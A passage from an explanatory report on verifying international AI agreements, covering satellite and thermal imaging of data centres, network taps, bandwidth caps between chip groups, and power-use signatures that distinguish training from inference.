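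| Cooling tower | Rectangular block with a few large round fan openings | 50 cm | Air-cooled condenser |
| Air-cooled chiller | Container-like box with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or better | Backup generator, if the image is too coarse to show fans |
| Backup generator | Thin rectangle without fans, one of a regular row beside the hall | 50 cm | Air-cooled chiller |

The size of a fan determines the image resolution needed to see it. A cooling tower fan 5.5 metres wide spans 11 pixels in an image with 50-centimetre pixels, but is smaller than a single pixel in the free 10-metre images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. A chiller fan 90 centimetres wide would span fewer than two pixels at 50 centimetres and three at 30. Sentinel-2 images can still show that someone has cleared land or put up a large building, and an analyst can then buy a sharper image. Commercial images cost from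 about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation, and cloud can spoil them.

No single feature identifies a data centre, so Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. A big building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI found a group of Amazon data centres there by searching the county for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings with an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. The Federation doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres without some idea of where to look, because the buildings may be too generic.

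Some cooling equipment is hidden from view. Operators usually keep water-cooled chillers indoors. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, though Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building. A state that wanted to hide a site might use the design anyway and spread its chips over more floor space.

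### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI turns a count of cooling units into an estimate of power. An analyst first identifies the type of unit, then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and the floor area of the unit where the type requires it. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these features into the heat that one unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

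$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n \times q}{k} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{facility}} = P_{\text{IT}} \times \mathrm{PUE}_{\text{peak}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of units and $q$ is the capacity of each. The cooling overhead, $k$, allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment also removes. Peak PUE is the ratio of the facility's total power capacity to its IT capacity. It tends to be slightly higher than the average PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

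One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. Cooling capacity has to lie between IT power and total power, so at a peak PUE of 1.2 the building could support 175 to 210 MW of IT equipment and draw 210 to 253 MW in total.

Epoch AI checked the cooling figure against a permit that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. An industry rule converts that flow to 212 MW, within 1 per cent of the model's figure. This is good evidence that the model sizes the towers correctly, but weaker evidence about heat. The flow is about 9,100 kilograms per second, and by the coolant formula, the industry rule gives the right heat only if the water cools by 5.6 degrees. If it cooled by 8 degrees, the same flow would remove about 305 MW. The permit also shows only what the towers can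 do, and the operator may be running them at half speed on a given day.

The general error is larger than the Omaha result suggests. Product specifications imply that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on the assumed operating conditions. Epoch AI's estimates have been closer than that in practice. They were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the actual cooling capacity, and elsewhere were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those same reference values after finding larger errors at first, so the comparison may overstate the model's accuracy at new sites.

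Misidentifying the equipment can distort an estimate more than any of this. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, but the units were actually air-cooled condensers. The analysts caught the mistake because the figure was implausible for a building of that size. A smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

Colossus, the xAI site in Memphis discussed in the previous section, has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation reports that Epoch AI used this equipment to estimate a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The range contains the published figure, but it would also have contained 220 or 480 MW. With the H100 conversion used earlier (1.27 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.25), it corresponds to 126,000 to 315,000 chips. An analyst with only this estimate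 could say that Colossus was one of the world's larger AI sites, but not whether it was keeping to a limit of 300 MW.

Errors of this kind, measured in megawatts, also grow with the size of the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, puts the IT power of xAI's newer Memphis site at 946 MW, based on the cooling model, satellite and drone images, and company disclosures. If Epoch AI's usual error applies (within a factor of 1.4, 80 per cent of the time), the true figure is probably between about 680 and 1,320 MW. That range is larger than the power of the entire first Colossus site.

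### Ajman and the builder's announcements

Satellite images are better at showing what someone has built and when. The Federation tested this on a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each on a 100,000-square-metre site.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. Images from late May and June show builders still covering the foundation layer with what looks like concrete, and the metal framing neared completion only around August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but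 concludes that the press release was probably optimistic or timed to make the project look further ahead than it was.

Khazna first promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was giving December 2026 for an "initial project phase". The images from that spring and summer fit the later date much better. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the first date was already ambitious when Khazna set it.

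The Ajman case is encouraging for a verifier who has a declaration to check, because a few images, several of them free, were enough to contradict one. Verifying a treaty would be harder. Khazna exaggerated its progress, but a state breaking a limit would understate what it was building, perhaps by declaring a warehouse and fitting it out as a data centre. The earliest image, from May 2024, was taken months before Khazna's announcement. It shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, from which an analyst could not have known that a data centre was coming.

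Construction images can also show the layout of the foundations, but only if they are taken in the weeks before the roof goes on. The Federation thinks analysts might use this layout to estimate how many rows of racks the finished hall will hold.

### What Heim and Pilz doubted

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the computing behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they said that the number and type of chips and the power consumption are all difficult to determine from an image. The Federation replies that images of the outside cannot show chips, but that they allow an independent check on visible infrastructure and construction, and support broad estimates of capacity.

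The two sides disagree less than it seems, since they mostly have different quantities in mind. Epoch AI's cooling model supports the Federation on power capacity, with the wide margins described above. Heim and Pilz are still right about power consumption, because an analyst who counts the fans cannot see how fast they turn.

Epoch AI uses images of a site to estimate its power, but not to identify its chips. When it does not know which chips a site uses, it infers them from records of who owns which chips. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site opening in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s. This approach is sensible for an American company with published accounts, but a state that had smuggled its chips or made them in secret would leave no such records.

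An ordinary image also cannot settle whether a finished building is in use. In March, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) described four of the eight buildings at Abilene as complete and roofed but not yet confirmed to be operating. It put the site's IT power at 421 MW at that time, and Epoch AI raised this to 824 MW using images up to July. So for a time, about half the eventual capacity of one of the world's most closely watched data centres was in buildings that might have been empty. Sources give different dates even for the first building. Epoch AI saw its chillers in place in June 2025 and judged it fully operational around 26 September, while an industry database that SynMax cites lists it as running from 31 July.

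### How thermal infrared imaging works

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. A thermal infrared sensor measures this radiation, so unlike an ordinary camera, it works at night. Ideally, it would show warm chillers at a working data centre and cold chillers at an idle one.

Free public thermal images are too coarse to separate one chiller from another. The thermal sensor on the American satellite Landsat 8 has a resolution of 100 metres, so each pixel shows the average for an area of 10,000 square metres. If cooling equipment covers 5 per cent of that area and is 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings, the pixel will appear only about half a degree warmer. Friedland (2025) explored using Landsat 8 data to assess the heat load of data centres, reasoning that the satellite's sensor resembles thermal sensors used on the ground. NASA also publishes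 surface temperatures at 70 metres from ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, but only between 54 degrees north and 54 degrees south, which excludes Moscow and all of Scandinavia.

The British company SatVu sells much sharper images. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, so more than 800 of its pixels fit into one of Landsat's. A row of chillers could fill several HotSat-2 pixels. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says that one image covers 16 square kilometres, which is enough for a whole campus but far too little for searching a country.

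HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of roughly 3.7 to 5 micrometres. As *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* explains, satellites that measure the absolute temperature of the sea use a pair of channels near 11 and 12 micrometres, because comparing the two corrects for water vapour in the air. HotSat-2 lacks that pair, so it should be better at showing that one chiller is warmer than its neighbour than at measuring the true temperature of either. A verifier would need accurate temperatures to estimate power in megawatts.

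The type of cooling also affects how bright the equipment looks to a thermal satellite, which mostly records heat from solid surfaces, such as metal casings and roofs, and very little from the warm air above them. A cooling tower sheds most of its heat by evaporating water and doesn't get very hot, so it should look fainter than air-cooled equipment removing the same 10 MW.

### Weather, sunlight and the heat island dispute

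Clouds block thermal images as they do ordinary ones, so a run of overcast weeks can leave a gap in the record. Wind disperses the heat. Sunlight is a harder problem, because it can make a dark roof hotter than any chiller in the afternoon. NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) notes that the temperature difference between cities and forested countryside may even reverse at night, depending on how well the materials in each hold heat. Images from late at night, when roofs have had time to cool, should show the heat from inside more clearly, since servers can run at the same load at midnight as at noon.

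Heating by sunlight can be mistaken for waste heat, as a dispute over a preprint illustrates. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite surface temperatures before and after data centres opened, using sites outside dense cities and a grid of 500-metre squares. It reports an average rise of about 2 degrees, with a range from 0.3 to 9.1, and a rise of 1 degree as far as 4.5 kilometres from the sites. It attributes the warming to waste heat. Masley, a blogger, replies that the warming almost certainly comes from sunlight on the new buildings, and that any large building would have the same effect.

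A rough calculation supports Masley. The heat of a 100 MW data centre, spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres (64 square kilometres), comes to 1.6 watts per square metre. That is less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that typically reaches the ground, averaged over day and night. It is very little to warm the ground by a degree, and many data centres are much smaller than 100 MW. The timing, however, supports Marinoni and colleagues, who find that the rise coincides with the start of operations, when the roof would already have been in the sun for months. But they do not compare the data centres with other new buildings, so a verifier could not use their result to tell a working data centre from a new supermarket.

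In an investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website, journalists built a statistical model to isolate the heat that appears at one data centre only when its servers are on. They then compared the pattern of that heat with the pattern at nearby reference buildings. Buildings warmed by the sun are hottest on the roof and cooler further out, but they found that the data centre's heat spread around the building.

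Thermometers on the ground avoid the problem of sunlit roofs because they measure the air. The Phoenix study was the first to measure air temperatures both upwind and downwind of data centres, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). It found that neighbourhoods a third of a mile away were 1.3 to 4 degrees Fahrenheit (0.7 to 2.2 degrees Celsius) warmer. This is evidence that outsiders can detect the heat of a working site without entering it, but they have to get within a few hundred metres, which a state with something to hide would be unlikely to allow.

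An operator can also release heat where satellites will barely detect it. According to the underwater study, a 200 MW cluster on the seabed would warm the surface by less than 0.3 degrees, about the sea's natural variation, if a current of 0.17 metres per second flowed past it. Most open coastal water moves faster. In a calm lake, however, a 150 MW cluster could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees. The calculation uses the coolant formula again, with the current as the coolant. It suggests a data centre on land could also hide much of its heat by piping it into a large river or the sea, though building the pipes and pumps might attract attention.

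### Has anyone shown that a data centre was running?

Companies that sell thermal images say they have detected AI computing from outside. The clearest published case is Abilene, where SynMax flew drones over the first two buildings in 2025. Every heat exchanger appeared warm, with a uniform pattern across the modules, and SynMax called this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads". The images are good evidence that the cooling system was carrying heat away, but they don't show that the heat came from AI, because any other computing would have warmed the exchangers just as well. SynMax itself expects the next two buildings to show some heat during testing, before they enter service. It gives no temperatures or measured load, and its analysts' judgement was not blind, because SynMax already knew from other sources that the first two buildings were running.

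The best-known satellite image is of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) published it in December 2025 as a picture of "near-real-time activity", and said that heat from the rooftop chillers and transformers showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, before its camera failed. The European Space Agency (ESA) dates that failure to December 2023, so the image was about two years old when SatVu released it. SatVu published no operating records from the mine to confirm which parts were running. If chillers at a bitcoin mine look like those at an AI site, a mine could also cause a false alarm.

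HotSat-2 has since imaged a closer analogue to a data centre, a gas liquefaction plant whose rows of air-cooled exchangers are similar to the hardware in air-cooled data centres. SatVu's *Hot or Not* describes heat visible along these rows, and matches the warm spots to the known layout of the equipment to conclude that the plant had started production. An image of a data centre in Abilene is already on sale, and UP42's catalogue page *SatVu* offers the underlying surface temperatures with such images.

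Nobody appears to have published the test a treaty would need, a comparison of thermal images of data centres with metered loads for the same hours. Without it, nobody has measured how often analysts mistake an idle site for a working one or the reverse, and it is unknown whether they could tell a site at 40 per cent load from one at 80. The Federation lists thermal imaging of working data centres as a subject for future research. The experiment would not be difficult. A company willing to share its hourly meter readings could have thermal images taken of its site by day and night, in summer and winter, and ask analysts who had not seen the readings to estimate the load.

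## What can network connections show?

Measuring traffic on the right network connections can help an inspector distinguish between thousands of computers training one model and the same computers doing separate jobs, because the traffic between them differs greatly in the two cases. Heat from a data centre shows that its computers are working, but not which of these they are doing.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Naci Cankaya last updated in April 2026, describes what external and internal traffic carry. External traffic, which crosses the data centre's boundary, consists of users' requests, the model's answers, and the connections staff use to manage the machines. Internal traffic is mostly data that AI chips exchange while sharing a calculation, along with data they read from or save to storage.

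### How little data leaves the building

Many home broadband connections could carry the text produced by hundreds of AI chips. An English word and the space after it need about six bytes, so a million words per second come to 48 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Cankaya uses figures that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published about its own servers to estimate that 256 chips of the H100's generation produce about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At three quarters of a word per token, producing a million words per second would take about 890 chips, which would draw 1.4 MW by the H100 conversion used earlier.

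The same words can also produce very different bandwidth readings. Companies commonly send each token to the user in a wrapper of labels and formatting, and Cankaya allows 250 bytes for each wrapped token. The output of the 256 chips then comes to 0.77 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), whereas the bare text would need only about 0.014 Gbit/s. An operator could therefore change the reading more than 50-fold by choosing another format, without changing the computation. The reading also depends on the size of the model, since a small model produces many more words than a large one for the same amount of computation.

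Other businesses send far more data. A high-definition video stream takes roughly 5 Mbit/s, so those 256 chips, which cost about $10 million with their servers, send out as much data as a video service with 150 viewers. For 200,000 chips, Cankaya's estimate scales up to about 600 Gbit/s, enough for 120,000 viewers.

Training needs even less external bandwidth, so low external traffic is not evidence that a site is idle. Ten trillion tokens of training text occupy about 45 terabytes (TB), which a site could download over 90 days at 46 Mbit/s. Staff could also bring the text in on disks. A finished model with $10^{12}$ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 TB and fits on a single disk.

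Reinhold and Reuter's proposal to measure external bandwidth is of limited use to AI inspectors, because a site that trains AI models doesn't do that work over outside connections. Growth in bandwidth helped Mandiant identify a Chinese cyber unit because such units work over those connections.

### Why training fills the internal network

Developers usually train a large model as several identical copies, each spread over a group of chips and working on different data. At every step, each copy calculates small corrections to its parameters, called gradients. The copies have to average their gradients before the next step, or they would become different models.

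A model with $10^{12}$ parameters has $10^{12}$ gradients, and at 2 bytes each they come to 2 TB per step. Over a link of 100 Gbit/s, sending them takes

$$t = \frac{10^{12} \times 2 \times 8}{10^{11}} = 160 \text{ seconds}$$

If the calculation for one step takes 10 seconds, the chips would spend 94 per cent of their time waiting. Each copy would need a connection of 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s) to finish the exchange in 10 seconds.

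Operators provide high bandwidth inside the building by running many fast links in parallel. Cankaya counts about 205 Tbit/s of capacity between one group of 256 chips and the rest of a cluster, roughly 270,000 times the group's estimated external traffic.

Inference doesn't need this exchange, because two copies of a finished model can answer different users without communicating. It still requires fast links within each copy, since a large model doesn't fit on one chip. DeepSeek spreads a single copy over as many as 18 servers when it generates answers. An inspector should therefore expect heavy traffic among the chips that hold one copy during both training and inference, but between copies mainly during training.

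### Training across several sites

When a developer splits a training run between two buildings, the buildings exchange gradients over an external connection. In the example above, this would need 1.6 Tbit/s, nearly three times what Cankaya estimates for 200,000 chips serving users. The traffic would also flow about equally in both directions between the same two places, whereas traffic with users goes to many places. A meter on the external connection should make conventional training across sites easy to spot.

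Distance is a minor obstacle to training across multiple sites. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal covers 4,800 kilometres in 24 milliseconds, a small fraction of a 10-second training step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run over 23 sites near existing gas power plants, joined by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network, and concludes that it is technically feasible. The sites would average 435 MW each, so their power and cooling equipment would still be conspicuous.

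The fibre itself would be much harder to spot. A single pair of modern fibres can carry more than 10 Tbit/s, and an ordinary cable contains many pairs. Satellite images might show a new route being dug, but a developer could avoid digging by leasing spare fibre in an existing cable. At a declared site, an inspector could list every fibre that enters the building and check the capacity of the optical equipment connected to it. If that equipment can carry terabits per second to another data centre, a limit on facility size should probably treat the two sites as one.

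*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a developer that replaces one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each smaller site would draw only about 6.5 MW, based on the paper's power figure. According to the paper, a state determined to break an agreement would probably accept a 30 per cent higher training cost to split its chips this way. The paper also warns that even small advances in training across multiple sites could force inspectors to monitor many smaller sites very invasively.

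### Training over slow links

Those advances have been considerable, and many build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the accumulated changes, so the sites exchange data less often. Later methods also compress the changes, which reduces the amount of data sent each time.

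In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested a version that also keeps training when one group of chips fails. They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters across eight loosely linked groups of chips. The method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, with almost no loss of quality. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 for the conventional version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the same method trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

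Other groups have trained models over the public internet. The table shows estimates of the computing used in four of these runs, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, alongside the $10^{25}$ FLOP benchmark used earlier.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of $10^{25}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.6% |
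| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 2.9% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.8% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.3% |

*Agora* (2026) describes how 330 participants, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days. Each participant held only one part of the model. The run was small, but it shows that the machines used for training no longer need to be of the same type or have the same owner.

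Covenant-72B was the largest of the four. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds combining their results, so the chips were computing for about 94.5 per cent of the time. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 per cent scored by Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. This is good evidence that the method works at this size, but Llama 2 came out in 2023, and the best models are now far better.

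The paper's bandwidth figures are not quite consistent. Lidin and colleagues give a ceiling of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and say that they compressed the updates 146-fold. Each participant's compressed update is then about 2 gigabytes, and each participant has to download the updates of up to 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. Downloading them in 70 seconds would require roughly 4 Gbit/s, so Lidin and colleagues may have meant megabytes rather than megabits. Either speed is far slower than the links inside a data centre, but 4 Gbit/s is much faster than most home connections.

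Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralised training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at the scale of the leading models. However, it argues that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather that much computing this decade. That forecast is less reassuring for a treaty, because a state that already owned chips at 20 sites would not have to recruit anyone to supply computing.

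A hundredfold reduction would cut the earlier 1.6 Tbit/s to 16 Gbit/s, which a large inference site could easily send to its users. An observer who measured only the volume of external traffic would then be unlikely to notice the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI chips, cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that networking restrictions are of "increasingly questionable" use for this reason. The review adds that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

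The review also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. That claim seems too strong for large runs. Slow links don't reduce the amount of calculation, and $10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days still takes about 3,200 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Those chips need about 5 MW in total, wherever they are, although each site's share may be small.

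### Copying traffic with network taps

An inspector could record more than the volume of traffic, which is the crudest measure. A network tap copies the data on a link without interrupting it. On an optical fibre, the tap can be a passive splitter, made by fusing two strands of glass so that 5 or 10 per cent of the light goes to the inspector's equipment. An active tap receives the data and sends it on again, which adds a delay but could also let the tap remove messages hidden in the timing or formatting.

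Cankaya proposes that the inspector's equipment should keep only a timestamp and a hash of the data it copies. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the data, and keeping it instead of the data protects the operator's secrets. The operator stores the data, and the inspector can later pick a hash at random and ask for the matching data. Trusted computers then repeat the declared work to check whether it produces the same data.

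| Position of the tap | What it copies | Estimated share of facility cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres leaving the building | Requests, answers, files and staff connections | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data and models as chips load or save them | 0.3–0.5% |
| Network between AI chips | Random samples of gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

External taps are cheap because they have little traffic to copy. Cankaya estimates that materials for a site with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000, even allowing for 100 times the expected traffic with users. Epoch AI puts the cost of xAI's first Colossus site at about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add about 0.01 per cent. Internal taps, at 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the site's cost, would add between $19 million and $140 million.

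All of these are paper estimates. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya lists the make-up of external traffic as an open question. If external traffic were much more than 100 times the expected traffic with users, the estimate for external taps would be too low. The storage figures are also unsettled, since the research note gives 0.3 to 0.5 per cent in its main text but 0.6 to 0.75 per cent in an appendix. But this kind of equipment is already in use at Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, which has 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading data.

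In principle, complete external taps could be enough on their own, because an operator's instructions to the machines and the results both have to cross the boundary. Cankaya's note gives a rough, untested estimate that active taps would still let through about 100 bits per second of hidden messages. Sending out a 2 TB model at that rate would take about 5,000 years, but a short command to start a secret job would take seconds. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying disks in or out.

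Internal taps would help to close that gap, but the 205 Tbit/s of traffic between one group of 256 chips and the rest of the cluster would soon fill any storage. Cankaya therefore suggests recording about 0.01 per cent of it at random. Even a small sample is useful because a set of gradients is practically unique to the model and data that produced it, and an operator running undeclared work could not predict which data the tap would record.

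Some traffic never passes through a point that is easy to tap. Chips in the same rack often communicate over copper cables, which a passive splitter cannot tap. Google closely connects its own chips in groups of more than 9,000, so a whole leading training run could fit inside one group and never cross a tap placed between groups. Baker and colleagues say that capturing all communication between chips would require redesigning some of the hardware next to the chips. They add that taps are useless on encrypted traffic unless someone shares the key, and that all such monitoring from outside the chips will leave a small fraction of computing unaccounted for.

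Network taps suit inference better than training. Cankaya's working paper proposes monitoring inference at a boundary around a few hundred chips, so that the heaviest traffic stays inside and only a modest amount crosses the taps. Checking a declared training run would require either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on some of its busiest links.

### Limiting internal bandwidth

If the aim is only to rule out large training runs, the parties could instead cap the traffic between groups of chips. The operator would agree to keep traffic too low for exchanging gradients but high enough for inference, and the inspector would measure its volume without looking at its contents. AI companies already use a similar limit for another purpose. Anthropic, for example, restricts the bandwidth out of its systems to make its models harder to steal.

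In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) first estimate the bandwidth needed to train and run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At each training step, every group of chips has to send 1.34 TB of gradients and receive as much. With a step every 10 seconds, this comes to about 270 GB per second. For inference, they assume 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens per second, with every token compressed to 2 bytes, which comes to 1.4 megabytes (MB) per second. On these figures, training needs nearly 200,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

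This gap depends on how the operator packages the tokens. At the 250 bytes per token that Cankaya allows, inference would need 180 MB per second and the ratio would fall to about 1,500. Training would still stand out, but a limit set for compressed tokens would be far too low for a company that sent them in the usual wrapper.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tested the idea on two servers joined by a 100 Gbit/s link, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. They installed software that recorded the traffic every 15 seconds, and ran several kinds of work.

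| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2–3 GB per second, continuously |
| Training with DiLoCo | Bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |

The proposed default limit is 1 to 10 Mbit/s, and the tests used 1 MB per second (8 Mbit/s). Both the conventional and the DiLoCo training runs exceeded that limit. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a burst far above anything in the inference tests.

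This result is compatible with the doubts about networking restrictions. In the test, conventional training used at least 100,000 times as much bandwidth as generating text, so a hundredfold saving still left a large gap. A limit just above what inference needs could therefore still separate training from inference, whereas one that allowed normal internet speeds could not. Covenant-72B would also have exceeded the proposed limit. Each participant's traffic averaged about 30 MB per second if it downloaded the updates of 19 others in every round.

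The limit is less effective if it only slows traffic instead of raising an alarm. At 1 MB per second, the 10 TB from the conventional run would take 116 days to send, but the 100 GB from the DiLoCo run would take 28 hours. Larger models exchange more data. With $10^{12}$ parameters and an exchange every 500 steps of 10 seconds, traffic would average 400 MB per second, far above the limit, though better compression could reduce that. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic form of DiLoCo and don't know whether a dangerous training run could manage with much less traffic.

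The limit could also flag permitted work. Image generation reached 70 per cent of the 1 MB limit with only one request every two seconds, so a busier server might exceed it. Loading a model onto the chips does exceed it, but the parties could allow for that because loading is rare and the data flows in only one direction. Short bursts could go undetected between readings taken 15 seconds apart, so the test system had a second alarm for traffic above 2 GB in an hour.

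Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they are fairly confident in their conclusions but less so in the details. Their monitoring ran on the operator's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". Their test also used four older chips and small models, which poorly represent a commercial cluster. At about the same time, the engineering firm Amodo prototyped a limit that runs on separate network processors, which might be harder to tamper with.

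New training methods could be a more lasting problem. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so much of the computing is inference and only a small part involves exchanging gradients. Another method, LoRA, trains only a small fraction of the parameters, so it also has little to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their limit would stop either method.

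A limit on bandwidth between groups of chips also does not restrict training within a group. The groups have to be fairly large, because one copy of a big model may need more than a hundred chips even for inference. In 90 days, an isolated group of 256 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is more than the whole Covenant-72B training run but only 8 per cent of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Google's groups contain more than 9,000 chips, so the parties would have to restrict links inside them as well.

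## Can power readings tell training from other uses?

Chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients, and a tap on the internal network can record the exchange. The chips also draw less power during it, because they do little calculation. If the resulting pattern in power use is distinctive enough, an inspector could recognise training with a power meter, without tapping the network.

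### Why training makes power swing

In a training run, no chip can start the next step until all have exchanged their gradients, so the chips calculate and wait together. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia explain that a chip can draw close to its maximum rated power while it calculates and close to its idle power while it communicates (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*). *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a design for a rack power supply, reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80 per cent within milliseconds.

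Because the chips work in step, their power swings add up, so the combined swing of 10,000 chips is 10,000 times that of one. If the chips fluctuated independently, many of the swings would cancel, and the total fluctuation would be only about 100 times that of one chip (the square root of 10,000). A synchronised pattern should therefore be easier to detect at a large site than at a small one, provided that one job occupies most of the chips.

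Inference has no such shared rhythm. Users' requests arrive at different times, and the software adds and removes them at every step, so the power varies irregularly. Demand should also rise when users are awake and fall when they sleep, whereas a training run needs about the same average power around the clock. Hourly readings would be enough to show this difference, but it is weak evidence because a company may serve users in several time zones or fill the quiet hours with other work.

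### Where the meter is and how often it reads

The same training run looks different at each point in the power supply.

| Position | What the meter measures | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cable of one chip | Current, including brief changes within a training step | Tens of thousands per second |
| Counters built into the chip | Average power, along with temperature, memory use and other signals | One per second |
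| Rack | Combined power of the servers | More than six per second, to capture swings of up to 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) |
| Building | All racks, plus cooling and other loads | At least two per second, each averaged over no more than half a second |
| Grid | The site mixed with other users of electricity | As for a building |

The figures for a building come from a simulation described below. A meter usually reports an average over a short period, and this shrinks a regular swing by the factor

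$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|$$

where $f$ is the number of swings per second and $\tau$ is the averaging time in seconds. With one swing per second, a half-second average preserves 64 per cent of the swing. A one-second average removes it completely, because every reading covers one high phase and one low phase.

Utilities typically compare planned and actual consumption over 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. A 15-minute average would cover about 900 of these swings and show none of them. This helps to reconcile the claim in *How to Catch a GPU* that a 10 MW site has no power signature that would distinguish it to an outside observer with the view of researchers who expect to recognise training. The claim is reasonable for ordinary utility data, while those researchers have a much faster meter in mind.

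### Traces from working data centres

The best published evidence that the swings are real comes from the companies that have to deal with them. Choukse and colleagues show the power use of racks of Nvidia H100 servers during a large training job. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The data were the operator's own, so it cooperated fully. However, the paper doesn't give the number of chips or show an inference job for comparison, so we can't use the trace to estimate how often an inspector would confuse training with inference.

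Choukse and colleagues say that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, and that several utilities have documented effects of synchronised computing on the grid. They compare this with an incident in January 2019, when a disturbance of about 200 MW at a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations in the grid that stopped only when the plant was disconnected. Instruments on the grid could presumably register a training run with swings of that size, but identifying the cause from a distance would be harder.

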